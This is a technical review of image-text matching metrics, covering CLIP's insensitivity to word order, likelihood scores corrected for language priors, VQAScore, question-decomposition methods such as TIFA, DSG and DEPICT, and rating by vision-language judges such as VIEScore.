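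A model that agrees better with human ratings isn't necessarily better at this kind of matching. ImageReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned on human ratings of generated images, reached 67.3% on TIFA160, about ten points above BLIP-2, but its group score on Winoground was only 12.8.

### Why contrastive training permits bag-of-words matching

A bag-of-words model treats a text as an unordered collection of words. CLIP's text encoder receives the words in order, but its training does little to make it use that order when matching a caption to an image.

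A random batch will hardly ever include "the grass is eating the horse" among the wrong captions for a photograph of a horse eating grass. If one did, and CLIP gave both captions the same similarity, the correct caption's probability would be at most one half, so the loss for that image would be at least log 2, or about 0.69. Training would have to separate the two captions to reduce the loss below that.

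In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model needs word order to find the right caption or image in a large collection. They scrambled the captions in COCO and Flickr30k, another photograph collection, for example by exchanging nouns and adjectives or by reordering groups of three words. Most of the models they tested lost only a little accuracy. Cutting each image into nine patches and shuffling them had a similarly small effect. Contrastive training is the same task on a larger scale, so a model can reach a low loss just by matching what a caption mentions to what an image contains.

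That experiment shows that a model can do without word order. The ARO benchmark tests whether models actually do, using more than 50,000 cases. CLIP chose the right caption for 63% of relations ("the dog is behind the tree" or "the tree is behind the dog") and 62% of attributes ("the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door"), where guessing would get 50%. When it had to choose between an original caption and four scrambled versions, it was right 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, where guessing would get 20%. CLIP therefore uses some information about word order, but far less than a person would.

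They added the missing comparisons to the training batches. For each caption, a program generated a wrong version by swapping nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts. They also added one of each image's three nearest neighbours to the batch. The model then had to match each image to its caption among twice as many texts, including one with almost the same words. The wrong captions match no image, so the text-to-image loss has no terms for them. After fine-tuning on COCO, the model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, 71% on attributes, and 86% and 91% on two word-order tests, with no substantial drop in performance on ordinary tasks.

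BLIP-2 also trains on mismatched pairs chosen to be difficult, but these combine images and captions already in the data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that choosing similar pairs does not seem to be enough to teach relations and word order. The caption of a similar photograph may mention a horse and grass, but it is unlikely to say that the grass is eating the horse.

Later work found that CLIP's vectors retain more information about which attribute belongs to which object than its choice of captions suggests. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the image and text vectors separately. Using artificial scenes with two objects, they trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict its attribute, such as the cube's colour, from CLIP's vector. They then tested the classifiers on combinations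 of object and attribute that never appeared in training. On the CLEVR dataset, accuracy was 96% from image vectors and 100% from text vectors. But when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time, and on two other artificial datasets 51% and 50%.

They give 12% as the chance level for the classifiers on CLEVR, which has eight colours. A stricter baseline is about 50%, since a model that knows which two colours are present only has to guess which belongs to the cube. They also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and classifiers on those vectors reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's results are still clearly higher, so its vectors seem to record which colour goes with which object, although the comparison between image and text does not use this information.

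If that is right, part of the fault can be fixed without retraining CLIP or encoding a collection of images again. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single linear transformation of the text vectors on captions with swapped attributes, and this improved results on ARO, on COCO and on SugarCrepe, a benchmark with more natural wrong captions. But their study covers only the link between objects and attributes, and does not show whether spatial relations and negation can be recovered in the same way.

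### Small errors in otherwise correct captions

Benchmarks that swap words in captions can seem artificial, because few captioning systems would write "the grass is eating a horse". Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) used a real model's errors in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*. They collected the wrong answers that ALBEF, fine-tuned for visual question answering, gave on a dataset of questions about photographs. The language model GPT-J then turned each question and answer into a caption-like sentence, such as "The title of the book is topology". They paired each wrong sentence with one built from the same question and the correct answer.

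The two sentences in a pair therefore share most of their words. Their average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .725, compared with .224 between correct human captions and incorrect machine captions in Composite. A metric can thus do well on Composite without having to detect one wrong word in an otherwise correct sentence.

Ahmadi and Agrawal tested CLIPScore and two other reference-free metrics, PAC-S and UMIC, on 38,383 such pairs. PAC-S uses a version of CLIP with further contrastive training on selected matching images and captions. UMIC fine-tunes a different model, UNITER, to tell reference captions from deliberately similar wrong ones. CLIPScore failed to rank the correct sentence higher in 46.3% of cases, UMIC in 46.0% and PAC-S in 46.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a sample of 2,000 pairs, the majority vote of five people was wrong in 15.4% of cases.

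Some of the pairs are faulty. When an expert checked 100 supposedly wrong answers, ten were correct, and GPT-J sometimes garbled a sentence. But the people in the comparison faced the same kind of pairs, so these faults can't explain the thirty-point gap between people and the metrics.

CLIPScore detected some kinds of error better than others. On questions about which sport a picture showed, sentences with correct answers averaged .584 (after rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1) and sentences with wrong answers averaged .480. Wrong answers scored higher than correct ones on questions about the number of objects (.475 against .468) and the time of day (.469 against .405). This pattern is consistent with CLIPScore's 87% on FOIL, where the error is always a noun phrase.

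Another experiment replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, a random one, or the name of some object in the picture. The last kind produces nonsense such as "The color of the grass is giraffe". Across 23,841 images and questions, CLIPScore averaged .501 for correct sentences, .474 for plausible errors, .458 for random answers and .526 for the nonsense. PAC-S also scored the nonsense above the correct sentences. UMIC scored the correct sentences higher, at .487 compared with .354 for the nonsense.

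The number of objects in a caption has a similar effect. The average CLIPScore was .449 for "There is a person", .512 when the sentence also named a second object, and .561 when it named a third. Even with its words shuffled, a sentence naming three objects averaged .540, more than a grammatical sentence naming two. The number of objects hardly affected UMIC scores. Captions that named a large object rather than a small one also scored higher on CLIPScore and PAC-S, but lower on UMIC. Ahmadi and Agrawal leave open whether these tendencies are faults, and a caption that mentions more of what is visible may be better. But a captioning system could exploit these tendencies by listing objects.

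None of the three metrics handled negation well; each gave the negated, false sentence the higher score in 41% to 44% of cases. They differed more on shuffled sentences. CLIPScore failed to score the correct word order higher in 34% of cases and UMIC in 9%, while PAC-S gave correct and shuffled sentences nearly equal averages, .548 and .539. UMIC's training on similar wrong captions may have helped it recognise well-formed captions, but it was no better than the others at distinguishing correct from wrong answers in fluent sentences.

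### The likelihood of the caption

A captioning model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so order matters throughout its training. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, turned this prediction into a score. For an image i and a text t made of m tokens, the model's probability for the whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

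P(t | i) = P(t₁ | i) × P(t₂ | t₁, i) × … × P(t_m | t₁, …, t_(m−1), i)

Their VisualGPTScore is the geometric mean of these m factors, which they calculate by averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the result. Averaging keeps long texts from scoring low merely because they have more factors, but it also lets padding with predictable words raise a caption's score. The text is already known, so the model can compute all the factors in one pass without generating anything. This takes about as much computation as a matching score from the same model.

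With BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, VisualGPTScore got 89% on ARO's relations, 95% on its attributes and over 99% on both tests of word order. BLIP's matching score got 59%, 90%, 45% and 51% on the same four tests. BLIP-2 shows the same contrast on the word order of COCO captions, where its matching score got 25%, close to the 20% expected by chance, and the likelihood from its Q-Former got 97%.

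Most of that success doesn't depend on the image. Lin and colleagues gave the same captions to OPT, a language model with no image input, and chose the caption to which it assigned the highest probability. This method scored 85% on relations, 80% on attributes and about 98% on word order. ARO's wrong captions include "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water", which a language model can reject as unlikely English.

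NegCLIP's results on ARO are also weaker evidence than they seem, since OPT scored higher on all four parts. SugarCrepe is a better test because its wrong captions are fluent, which makes text alone a poor guide. On SugarCrepe, NegCLIP scored 88% on captions with a replaced word (CLIP scored 81%), 76% on exchanged words (CLIP 63%) and 90% on added details (CLIP 75%). So the extra training improved the match between image and text, but probably by less than the gains on ARO suggest.

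Favoring more common sentences doesn't help on Winoground. Without correction, BLIP's likelihood got a text score of about 27, hardly above the chance level of 25. The model's language prior, its tendency to assign some texts a high likelihood whatever the image shows, was often so strong that the same caption scored higher for both images.

### Correcting for the language prior

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let P stand for probabilities in the model's training data and Q for probabilities in the set of captions under test. Lin and colleagues assume that a given text goes with the same kinds of images in both, so that P(i | t) = Q(i | t), and that only the frequency of the texts differs. For a fixed image,

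Q(t | i) ∝ P(i | t) × Q(t) ∝ P(t | i) × Q(t) / P(t)

The second step writes P(i | t) as P(t | i)P(i)/P(t) and drops P(i), which is the same for every caption of the image. The model supplies P(t | i), but Q(t) is usually unknown. If texts are as common in the test as they were in training, Q(t) equals P(t) and the likelihood needs no correction. If every candidate caption is equally likely beforehand, Q(t) is constant and the right score is P(t | i)/P(t). To cover the cases in between, they assume that Q(t) is proportional to P(t)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. The score becomes

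P(t | i) / P(t)^α

Suppose an image shows people posing in a kitchen. The caption "people are cooking in a kitchen" is wrong but common, and the model gives it a log probability of −18 with the image and −20 without it. The correct caption, "people are posing in a kitchen", is less usual and gets −20 with the image and −26 without it. The logarithm of the corrected score is log P(t | i) − α log P(t), which gives

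- for the wrong caption, −18 + 20α
- for the right caption, −20 + 26α

With α at 0, the wrong caption wins by 2, which means that the model finds it about seven times as probable. The right caption wins once 6α is greater than 2, that is, once α exceeds 1/3. With α at 1, the scores are 2 and 6. The image has made the wrong caption about seven times as probable as it was without the image, and the right caption about 400 times. (The example uses total log probabilities. As long as the captions have equally many tokens, averaging over tokens leaves the threshold at 1/3.)

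At α = 1, the logarithm of the score is the pointwise mutual information between text and image, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. This measure inflates the scores of rare texts, which is another reason to allow smaller values of α.

P(t) still has to be estimated, because a captioning model always requires an image as input. In principle, one can average P(t | i) over many training images. Lin and colleagues instead used images of random noise. These contain nothing to describe, so the probability of a caption mainly reflects how likely the model is to produce it regardless of the image. On Winoground, three noise images gave a text score of 36.0 with the best α, while 1,000 training images gave 35.2.

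Estimating P(t) from noise images was less reliable for searching large collections. Averaging each caption's likelihood over the test images worked much better and needed no extra model runs, since the search already computes those likelihoods. On Flickr30k, the uncorrected likelihood ranked a correct caption first for 34.6% of images. Full correction with α = 1 raised this to 58.7% when P(t) came from the test images, but lowered it to 27.8% when P(t) came from three noise images.

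### Where the correction helped

For BLIP, the correction improved the choice of caption on all five benchmarks below. EqBen is similar to Winoground. In the ImageNet test, the model chooses among 1,000 labels for a photograph. For COCO and Flickr30k, the figures are the percentage of images for which a correct caption ranked first, and P(t) was estimated from the test images.

| Benchmark | α = 0 | α = 1 | α tuned on separate data | BLIP's matching score |
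|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text score | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 | 35.5 |
| EqBen, text score | 9.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| COCO | 19.7 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 71.9 |
| Flickr30k | 34.6 | 58.7 | 63.6 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet | 18.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 37.4 |

The correction produces large gains, but from a low baseline. Even with a tuned α, the likelihood performed far worse than the matching score on COCO and Flickr30k, and the two were nearly equal on Winoground. With BLIP-2, however, the correction raised the Winoground text score from 25.3 to at best 34.3, while the model's matching score reached 42.5.

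Setting α = 1 also raised LLaVA-1.5's text score on Winoground from 36.3 to 44.3 and its group score from 24.8 to 27.5. CLIPScore with the original ViT-B/32 had a group score of 8.8 in the same comparison. On EqBen, LLaVA-1.5's group score rose from 21.4 to 29.3.

On ARO the correction lowered accuracy, because it removed the preference for normal English that had led BLIP to the right captions. With α = 1, BLIP's accuracy fell from 89% to 68% on relations and from 99% to 32% on the word order of COCO captions. On Crepe, another benchmark with many unnatural wrong captions, accuracy on exchanged phrases fell from 78% to 28%.

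Setting α to 1 can lower accuracy even when the wrong captions are fluent, as in SugarCrepe. For replaced words, it lowered BLIP's accuracy from 93.3% to 83.2%, while a tuned α raised it to 95.1%. The best α has to be found using data like the captions to be scored, so even a reference-free score requires collecting some human judgments.

If the correction were needed only because training and test captions differ, the best α for BLIP's own training data would be 0. But on samples of 100 to 5,000 training pairs, Lin and colleagues found best values from .54 to .84. They suggest that the model overestimates the likelihood of common texts, so that its estimate of P(t | i) is the true value multiplied by P(t)^β. Its estimate of P(t) is then P(t)^(1+β), and the best α on training data is β/(1 + β).

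By that formula, the four samples imply values of β between about 1.2 and 5.3. A fixed property of the model shouldn't vary that much, so the formula can describe the bias only roughly. It does explain why some correction helps even when the test captions are typical of the training data.

The prior is less of a problem for scoring generated images. All the images for one prompt share the same P(t), so α cannot change their order. LLaVA-1.5's image score on Winoground was 37.0 with and without the correction. In tests of finding the image for a COCO caption, BLIP's uncorrected likelihood ranked the correct image first 55.6% of the time and its matching score did so 54.8% of the time, although the likelihood was far worse at finding the caption for an image.

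The text's prior probability matters again when comparing scores across prompts, since an ordinary prompt gets a higher likelihood than an odd one even if both images are perfect. VQAScore, a later method from Lin and colleagues, instead uses the likelihood that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so the probability of the prompt's wording no longer enters the score directly.

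## Scoring by questions the model answers about the image

A model trained to answer questions about images can score how well an image matches a prompt if the prompt is put inside a question. VQAScore uses a single question about the whole prompt. Other methods use a language model to split the prompt into smaller questions, then combine the answers.

### The probability of "Yes"

For the prompt "The moon is over the cow", the model receives the image and the question "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?", with a request to answer yes or no. The score for image i and text t is the probability that it answers "Yes":

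VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, question(t))

To choose the next token of an answer, the model computes a logit z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities:

P("Yes") = exp(z_Yes) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

If "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 1 and every other token has negligible probability, the score is e² / (e² + e), or about .73. Lin and colleagues also multiply by the probability that the answer ends after "Yes", which makes little difference. The calculation takes only one pass through the model, as does computing the likelihood of a caption.

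A written answer would discard most of this information. If two images for the same prompt get "Yes" probabilities of .90 and .60, the written answer is "Yes" for both, and only the probabilities show which image the model rates as the better match. Probabilities also help when a model outputs "Yes" too often. If it gives .95 to a correct image and .70 to a wrong one, its answer about the wrong image is false, but the scores still rank the two images correctly.

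On Winoground, Lin and colleagues compared written answers with probabilities from the same model. The group score was 15.3 with written answers and 46.0 with probabilities. The text and image scores with written answers were also 15.3. All three must be equal when each image-caption pair can get only one of two values, because a correct pair then outranks a wrong one only if the model says "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Passing any of the three tests therefore requires four correct answers.

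Part of the gap therefore arises because Winoground counts ties as failures. Scoring at random gives a group score of 16.7, while always tying gives zero. Penalizing ties is reasonable if the score is needed to choose between images, but it means the written answers weren't necessarily worse than guesses, despite their group score of 15.3.

Probabilities are less useful when the model has already reasoned its way to an answer. *DEPICT* tested the single question on Qwen3.5-27B, with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and produced more ties. The correlation with human ratings fell from .71 to .66 on a sample of 100 prompts from GenAI-Bench. But the Winoground group score rose from 75.5 to 78.2, so reasoning may still help when choosing between two candidates.

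The wording of the question matters more for some models than for others. Across sixteen wordings, the Winoground group score ranged from 40.8 to 46.5 for CLIP-FlanT5, Lin and colleagues' own model, and from 18.2 to 35.0 for LLaVA-1.5. Asking CLIP-FlanT5 to reply "correct or wrong" and reading the probability of "Correct" lowered its score to 18.0. A published VQAScore is therefore hard to reproduce without the exact question and answer.

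VQAScore also needs access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 with vision did not provide them when Lin and colleagues ran their tests, but *GenAI-Bench* notes that the interfaces for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did.

### Results with the models of 2024

Lin and colleagues ran VQAScore on InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-FlanT5. The table compares the results with BLIP-2's matching score, the stronger of the two simple baselines in the previous section.

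| Test | Chance | BLIP-2 matching | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | 16.7 | 17.5 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 46.0 |
| TIFA160, pairwise accuracy | not given | 57.5 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 71.2 |
| DrawBench, AUROC | 50.0 | 60.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 85.3 |
| EditBench, AUROC | 50.0 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 77.0 |
| COCO-T2I, AUROC | 50.0 | 70.7 | 83.0 | 79.4 | 85.0 |

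All three models beat BLIP-2's matching score on every test. The 1.3-point gap between InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on Winoground is not meaningful, since a change of wording can shift either score by more than that. CLIP-FlanT5's lead on Winoground is too large to be explained by wording, but it leads InstructBLIP by only one to three points on the other four tests.

CLIP-FlanT5 also did well on the kinds of prompt where CLIPScore had almost completely failed. Its Winoground group scores were 54.9 for counting, 49.0 for comparisons and 60.0 for negation, while CLIPScore got at most 7.8 on any of them. Some of these categories have few examples.

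For captions, the size of the improvement depends on the statistic. VQAScore's Pearson correlation with the crowd workers' votes in Flickr8K-CF was .58 to .65 across the three models, compared with .44 for CLIPScore. Kendall's tau rose only from .34 to .36–.37. VQAScore was therefore more linearly related to the share of yes votes than CLIPScore, but it ordered the captions only slightly better.

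*GenAI-Bench* examined cases in which CLIP-FlanT5 disagreed with human raters. The model miscounted objects when there were many and missed small details in the image. It also interpreted ambiguous wording differently from the raters, such as taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. More capable models may fix the first two problems, but an ambiguous prompt has no single correct score.

### Does it help to read the image and question together?

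Lin and colleagues argue that LLaVA-1.5 is at a disadvantage because the question can't change how it encodes the image, whereas people look at a picture differently depending on what they want to find out. To build CLIP-FlanT5, they replaced LLaVA-1.5's language model, from the Llama-2 family, with Google's FlanT5. FlanT5 has an encoder in which all image and question tokens can influence one another, followed by a decoder that writes the answer.

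They kept the rest of the design as similar as they could. Both models use the same frozen CLIP image encoder, the same 665,000 training samples of questions about images, and the same two training stages. FlanT5 required splitting conversations into single questions, so they retrained LLaVA-1.5 on the split data too, and its results stayed the same. Model size doesn't explain the difference either. FlanT5 got a group score of 34.8 with 3 billion parameters, while Llama-2 got 21.8 with 7 billion and 29.8 with 13 billion.

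These controls show that FlanT5 is the better language model for this task, but they don't show that its two-way encoder is the reason. Google had also trained FlanT5 on more than 400 language datasets, many of them for difficult question answering. A cleaner test would train the same language model twice and change only which tokens can influence which.

The InstructBLIP results also show that reading the image and question together is not enough for a high score. The InstructBLIP model tested here uses an 11-billion-parameter FlanT5, as the largest CLIP-FlanT5 does, and its Q-Former reads the question while extracting information from the image. It still scored only 28.5 on Winoground. InstructBLIP passes the image through 32 vectors and had different training data, and either could have lowered its score.

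Training on questions about images had a larger effect than the choice of language model. After training on captions alone, the FlanT5 version got a group score of 11.0 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 version got 0.8. Adding the question data raised their scores to 46.0 and 29.8.

### Splitting the prompt into questions

A single probability doesn't reveal what is wrong with an image. To find out, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 list the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. The correct answer to one is "yes", and the answer to the other is the element itself. For "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 wrote these twelve questions:

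| Element | Question answered "yes" | Second question | Its expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Is this a dog? | What animal is in the picture? | dog |
| ocean | Is there an ocean? | What type of place is this? | ocean |
| wet | Is the dog wet? | Is the dog wet or dry? | wet |
| beach | Is this a beach? | What type of place is this? | beach |
| standing | Is the dog standing? | What is the dog doing? | standing |
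| next to | Is the dog next to the ocean? | Is the dog next to or in the ocean? | next to |

Some of these questions are poor. For example, "What type of place is this?" appears twice, with different expected answers. TIFA therefore gives the prompt and the questions to another language model, UnifiedQA, which answers each question once with a list of choices and once without. TIFA keeps a question only if the answer chosen from the list matches GPT-3's and the answer given without the list uses nearly the same words. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only seven unreasonable.

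A vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the TIFA score is the share it gets right. If ten questions remain and the model answers eight correctly, the score is 0.8.

On the 800 images of TIFA160, Hu and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation with human ratings of .60 for TIFA, using the mPLUG model to answer the questions, and .33 for CLIPScore. They had told raters to grade images by how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, collected new ratings for the same prompts and generators. Against the new ratings, TIFA's correlation was only .35 and CLIPScore's was .28. Much of TIFA's original lead therefore depended on the raters.

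Cho and colleagues also found faults in the questions. On a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged that only 65% of TIFA's questions were free of duplication and 79% asked about a single fact. Questions about things missing from the image could also produce contradictory answers. For example, a model shown an image for "A man in a wet suit is surfing" answered that there was no man but that the man was surfing.

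Their method, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), uses a language model to break the prompt into the smallest facts that an image could confirm, turn each fact into a yes-or-no question, and then list which facts presuppose others. On the same sample, 97.5% of DSG's questions were not duplicates and 96.5% asked about a single fact.

DSG turns "an ostrich standing on a couch" into four questions. The last column gives made-up probabilities for an image of an ostrich standing on grass. In this example, the model wrongly answers yes to the last question.

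| Fact | Question | Presupposes | P("Yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| ostrich | Is there an ostrich? | nothing | .95 |
| couch | Is there a couch? | nothing | .10 |
| standing | Is the ostrich standing? | ostrich | .90 |
| on the couch | Is the ostrich on the couch? | ostrich, couch | .60 |

The model's written answers would be "Yes", "No", "Yes" and "Yes", for a score of .75. DSG changes the last answer to "No" because there is no couch, so the score falls to .50.

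This rule made individual answers more reliable but hardly affected the overall score. When Google's PaLI answered the questions, the share of its answers that matched people's answers rose from 65.2% to 73.8%. The correlation with ratings of whole images was .57 with or without the rule.

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with the benchmark GenEval 2 in 2025, uses the probabilities instead of the written answers. In the example, the arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is .64, and the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is .48. A low probability for one detail lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean suits users who need every detail to be right. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both means, with Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions.

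*DEPICT* compared yes-or-no answers with probabilities on the same questions. With Qwen3.5-27B, using probabilities raised the Winoground group score from 48.5 to 64.8. The correlation with human judgments on GenAI-Bench rose less, from .51 to .55.

### Why decomposition did worse on Winoground

On Winoground, splitting a prompt into several questions did worse than asking a single question. With InstructBLIP answering the questions for every method, Lin and colleagues got group scores of 14.5 for TIFA, 14.0 for DSG and 11.3 for VQ2, a similar method that averages the probabilities of free-form answers. VQAScore, which asks the single question, got 28.5. With LLaVA-1.5, the three decomposition methods scored between 10.0 and 15.5, and VQAScore got 29.8.

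For TIFA and DSG, these comparisons change two things at once, because both methods use written answers and VQAScore uses a probability. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects on CLIP-FlanT5:

| Question | Written answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| DSG's questions | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| One question about the whole prompt | 15.3 | 46.0 |

Using probabilities roughly triples the group score in both rows. But the single question still scores much higher when both methods use probabilities, so the other method's questions must also be lowering its score.

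Winoground's captions differ in how their parts fit together, and splitting a caption into questions can easily lose this information. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG's questions included "Is the someone happy?", "Is there another person?" and "Is there a phone?". An image in which the angry person is on the phone and the happy person is sitting would pass all three. One of VQ2's questions was "What part of the sun is above the cow?", with "the moon" as the expected answer.

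*DEPICT* found the same weakness with a much newer model. When Qwen3.5-27B broke captions into facts as DSG does, 13% of Winoground's caption pairs produced identical sets of questions. Both captions in such a pair get the same score for any image, so the method always fails on these pairs. When the model wrote questions directly from the whole caption, 0.5% of pairs had identical sets, and the group score rose from 44.8 to 65.8.

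The models also answered "Yes" too often. LLaVA-1.5 did so for 80% of DSG's questions on Winoground whose correct answer was "No". In Cho and colleagues' tests, PaLI scored images higher than people did when answering the same questions. Averaged over all prompts, images by Stable Diffusion v2.1 scored 80.5% with PaLI and 59.1% with people, and images by Google's Imagen scored 83.9% and 66.2%. PaLI still ranked the generators in the same order as people did, so its scores were more useful for ranking generators than for estimating how many details they got right.

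Decomposition is more competitive on ordinary prompts. On TIFA160, with InstructBLIP answering, VQAScore had higher pairwise accuracy than DSG (70.1% compared with 61.8%), but DSG had the higher Pearson correlation (.63 compared with .59), and Kendall's tau was nearly equal. On the more demanding prompts of GenAI-Bench, with CLIP-FlanT5 answering, VQAScore had a Pearson correlation of .50, compared with .29 for DSG.

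### When the right answer is "no"

DSG and Soft-TIFA treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. In October 2026, *DEPICT* showed that this fails badly when a prompt says something should be absent. For "a table with no cup", a language model may well generate the questions "Is there a table?" and "Is there a cup?". For a correct image, the answer to the second question should be "no", but a method that counts only "yes" as correct lowers the image's score.

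DEPICT, the method that the paper proposes, asks each question twice. The model answers once from the image and once from the caption alone, without seeing the image. The score for the question is the probability that two independent answers would be the same:

agreement = P(yes | image) × P(yes | caption) + P(no | image) × P(no | caption)

Suppose the probability of "yes" to the cup question is .05 from the image and .03 from the caption. The old rule gives the image .05 for this question. If "no" takes up the rest of the probability in each case, agreement is .05 × .03 + .95 × .97, or about .92. DEPICT reads the probability of "no" separately, so agreement is lower if the model gives some probability to other words.

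Each question also has a weight, equal to the difference between the caption-only probabilities of "yes" and "no". The cup question has a weight of .97 − .03, or .94. If the caption leaves the answer open, both probabilities are near .5, so the weight is close to zero and the question has little effect on the score.

Suppose we are choosing between two images. The table question gets .98 from either image and .99 from the caption, while the cup question gets .05 from the correct image and .95 from the incorrect one, which shows a cup.

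| Image | Average P(yes), the old rule | Weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Table without a cup | .52 | .95 |
| Table with a cup | .97 | .53 |

The old rule prefers the wrong image by a wide margin, and agreement reverses the order.

*DEPICT* tested both rules on a part of NegBench with 5,914 photographs, each with one correct caption and three wrong ones, so choosing at random would get 25%. Some captions mention only what is present, some only what is absent, and some both. With Qwen3.5-27B and the same questions, the agreement rule with weights raised accuracy from 19.1% to 88.3%.

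When the correct caption was purely negative, the old rule was right in only 2.6% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the new one. The old rule also did poorly on purely positive captions, at 48.3% compared with 91.2%, probably because some of the wrong captions deny something visible. If a photograph shows a bottle, "no bottle" is false, but the old rule rewards it because the answer to "Is there a bottle?" is "yes".

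The rise from 19% to 88% fixes a flaw in decomposition, but the gain over the alternatives is much smaller. VQAScore already had an accuracy of 84.7%, since its one question includes the word "no". The 19% is also partly due to the choice of questions. *DEPICT* instructed the model to phrase every question positively, which makes "no" the right answer for absent objects. A method that asked "Is the table free of cups?" could keep "yes" as its expected answer. DSG used its own questions and got 34.7%, but when the model extracted facts in DSG's way, it found none in 47% of the purely negative captions.

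The old rule also caused problems outside NegBench. Only 3% of the questions for GenAI-Bench had "no" as the expected answer. But on that benchmark's negation prompts, Soft-TIFA's correlation with human ratings was .06, compared with .53 for VQAScore and .60 for DEPICT.

The agreement rule relies on the model reading the caption correctly, which it usually does. In a check of about 12,500 questions on NegBench captions with a negation, the model's answer from the caption was right 97.6% of the time. Misreading the image is a bigger problem. In one case, the model correctly answered from the caption that there should be no bottle, but wrongly answered from the image that there was one, and it ranked the correct caption third of four. Agreement can also be misleading, because the same model gives both answers. If it tends to report a detail regardless of the input, the two answers will match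 even when the caption doesn't fit the image.

DEPICT's final score averages weighted agreement and VQAScore. Including VQAScore restores context that the separate questions lose, but the average doesn't do better on every test. It reached 86.9% accuracy on NegBench, slightly below agreement alone, and a group score of 74.5 on Winoground, compared with 75.5 for VQAScore alone.

The extra questions also take time. On GenAI-Bench, *DEPICT* measured 0.10 seconds per image for VQAScore, 0.36 for Soft-TIFA and 0.49 for DEPICT, all with Qwen3.5-27B on one graphics processor. Most of the added time goes into writing the questions, which can be reused for every image made from the same prompt.

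### Finding the detail that failed

Separate answers can show that an image has the right objects in the wrong colours, or that a generator does poorly on one kind of request. Hu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion did well on animals, colours and materials but poorly on shapes, counts and spatial relations. VQAScore could reveal such a pattern only if its scores were compared across different kinds of prompts, and it couldn't identify which detail was wrong in a particular image.

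The reliability of such a diagnosis depends on the kind of question. In Cho and colleagues' tests, PaLI's answers matched people's for 84% of questions about colour, 78% about spatial relations, 67% about counts, 21% about style and 14% about text within the image. When asked whether an image contained particular words, PaLI nearly always answered "Yes" if the image contained any text. People often found the style questions difficult too. Raters disagreed about whether a painting was "highly detailed", and few could judge whether an image was "8k".

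A reported fault also becomes less reliable as generators improve. Suppose the model answers 85% of questions correctly, whether or not the detail is right. If a generator gets 20% of details wrong, the model correctly reports a fault on 17% of questions and wrongly reports one on 12%, so about 59% of the reported faults are real. If the generator gets only 5% of details wrong, about 23% are real.

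In 2023, Hu and colleagues found that less than a quarter of mPLUG's wrong answers were due to its own errors, and the rest were due to errors in the image. They tested much weaker image generators than today's, so the proportion may be different now, even though question-answering models have also improved.

A second model can answer the same questions as a check on the first. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* does this on GenEval 2, using InternVL3.5-38B to answer the questions already put to Qwen3-VL-8B. A fault that both models report, such as a missing couch, is more likely to be real, though models with similar training can make the same mistake. If only one model reports it, someone should look at the image.

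## Asking the model for a rating

VQAScore and DSG measure how well an image matches its prompt, but they don't cover distorted faces or edits that spoil the rest of a photograph. A model that follows written instructions can rate these problems too, if the instructions describe what to look for. A model used this way is called a judge. It takes a rating scale described in words and outputs a number, usually with reasons.

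### How VIEScore arrives at a number

*VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) asks the judge to play a professional digital artist who evaluates an AI-generated image by a set of rules. The judge must reply in a fixed, machine-readable format with a list of scores and a short explanation. It evaluates semantic consistency (how well the image follows everything the generator was given) and perceptual quality separately.

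The scores for consistency depend on the task. An image made from a prompt alone gets one score, from 0 if it doesn't follow the prompt at all to 10 if it follows the prompt perfectly. For an edited image, the judge sees the original and the edited version, and gives one score for how well the edit succeeded and one for how little else changed. If the generator had to combine two given objects in a new scene, the judge gives three scores, one for following the prompt and one for each object's likeness.

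The judge always gives two scores for quality. The first is for naturalness, including shadows, lighting and sense of distance, and the second is for freedom from artifacts such as distortions, watermarks and unusual body parts. The judge uses only the generated image to score quality. When Ku and colleagues also gave GPT-4V the prompt and the input images, the correlation between its quality scores and people's fell from .43 to .23 on text-guided editing, and from .30 to .07 on combining objects.

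VIEScore then takes the lowest score in each group and the geometric mean of the two. If the consistency scores are a₁, a₂, … and the quality scores are b₁, b₂, …, the overall score is

O = √(min(a₁, a₂, …) × min(b₁, b₂, …))

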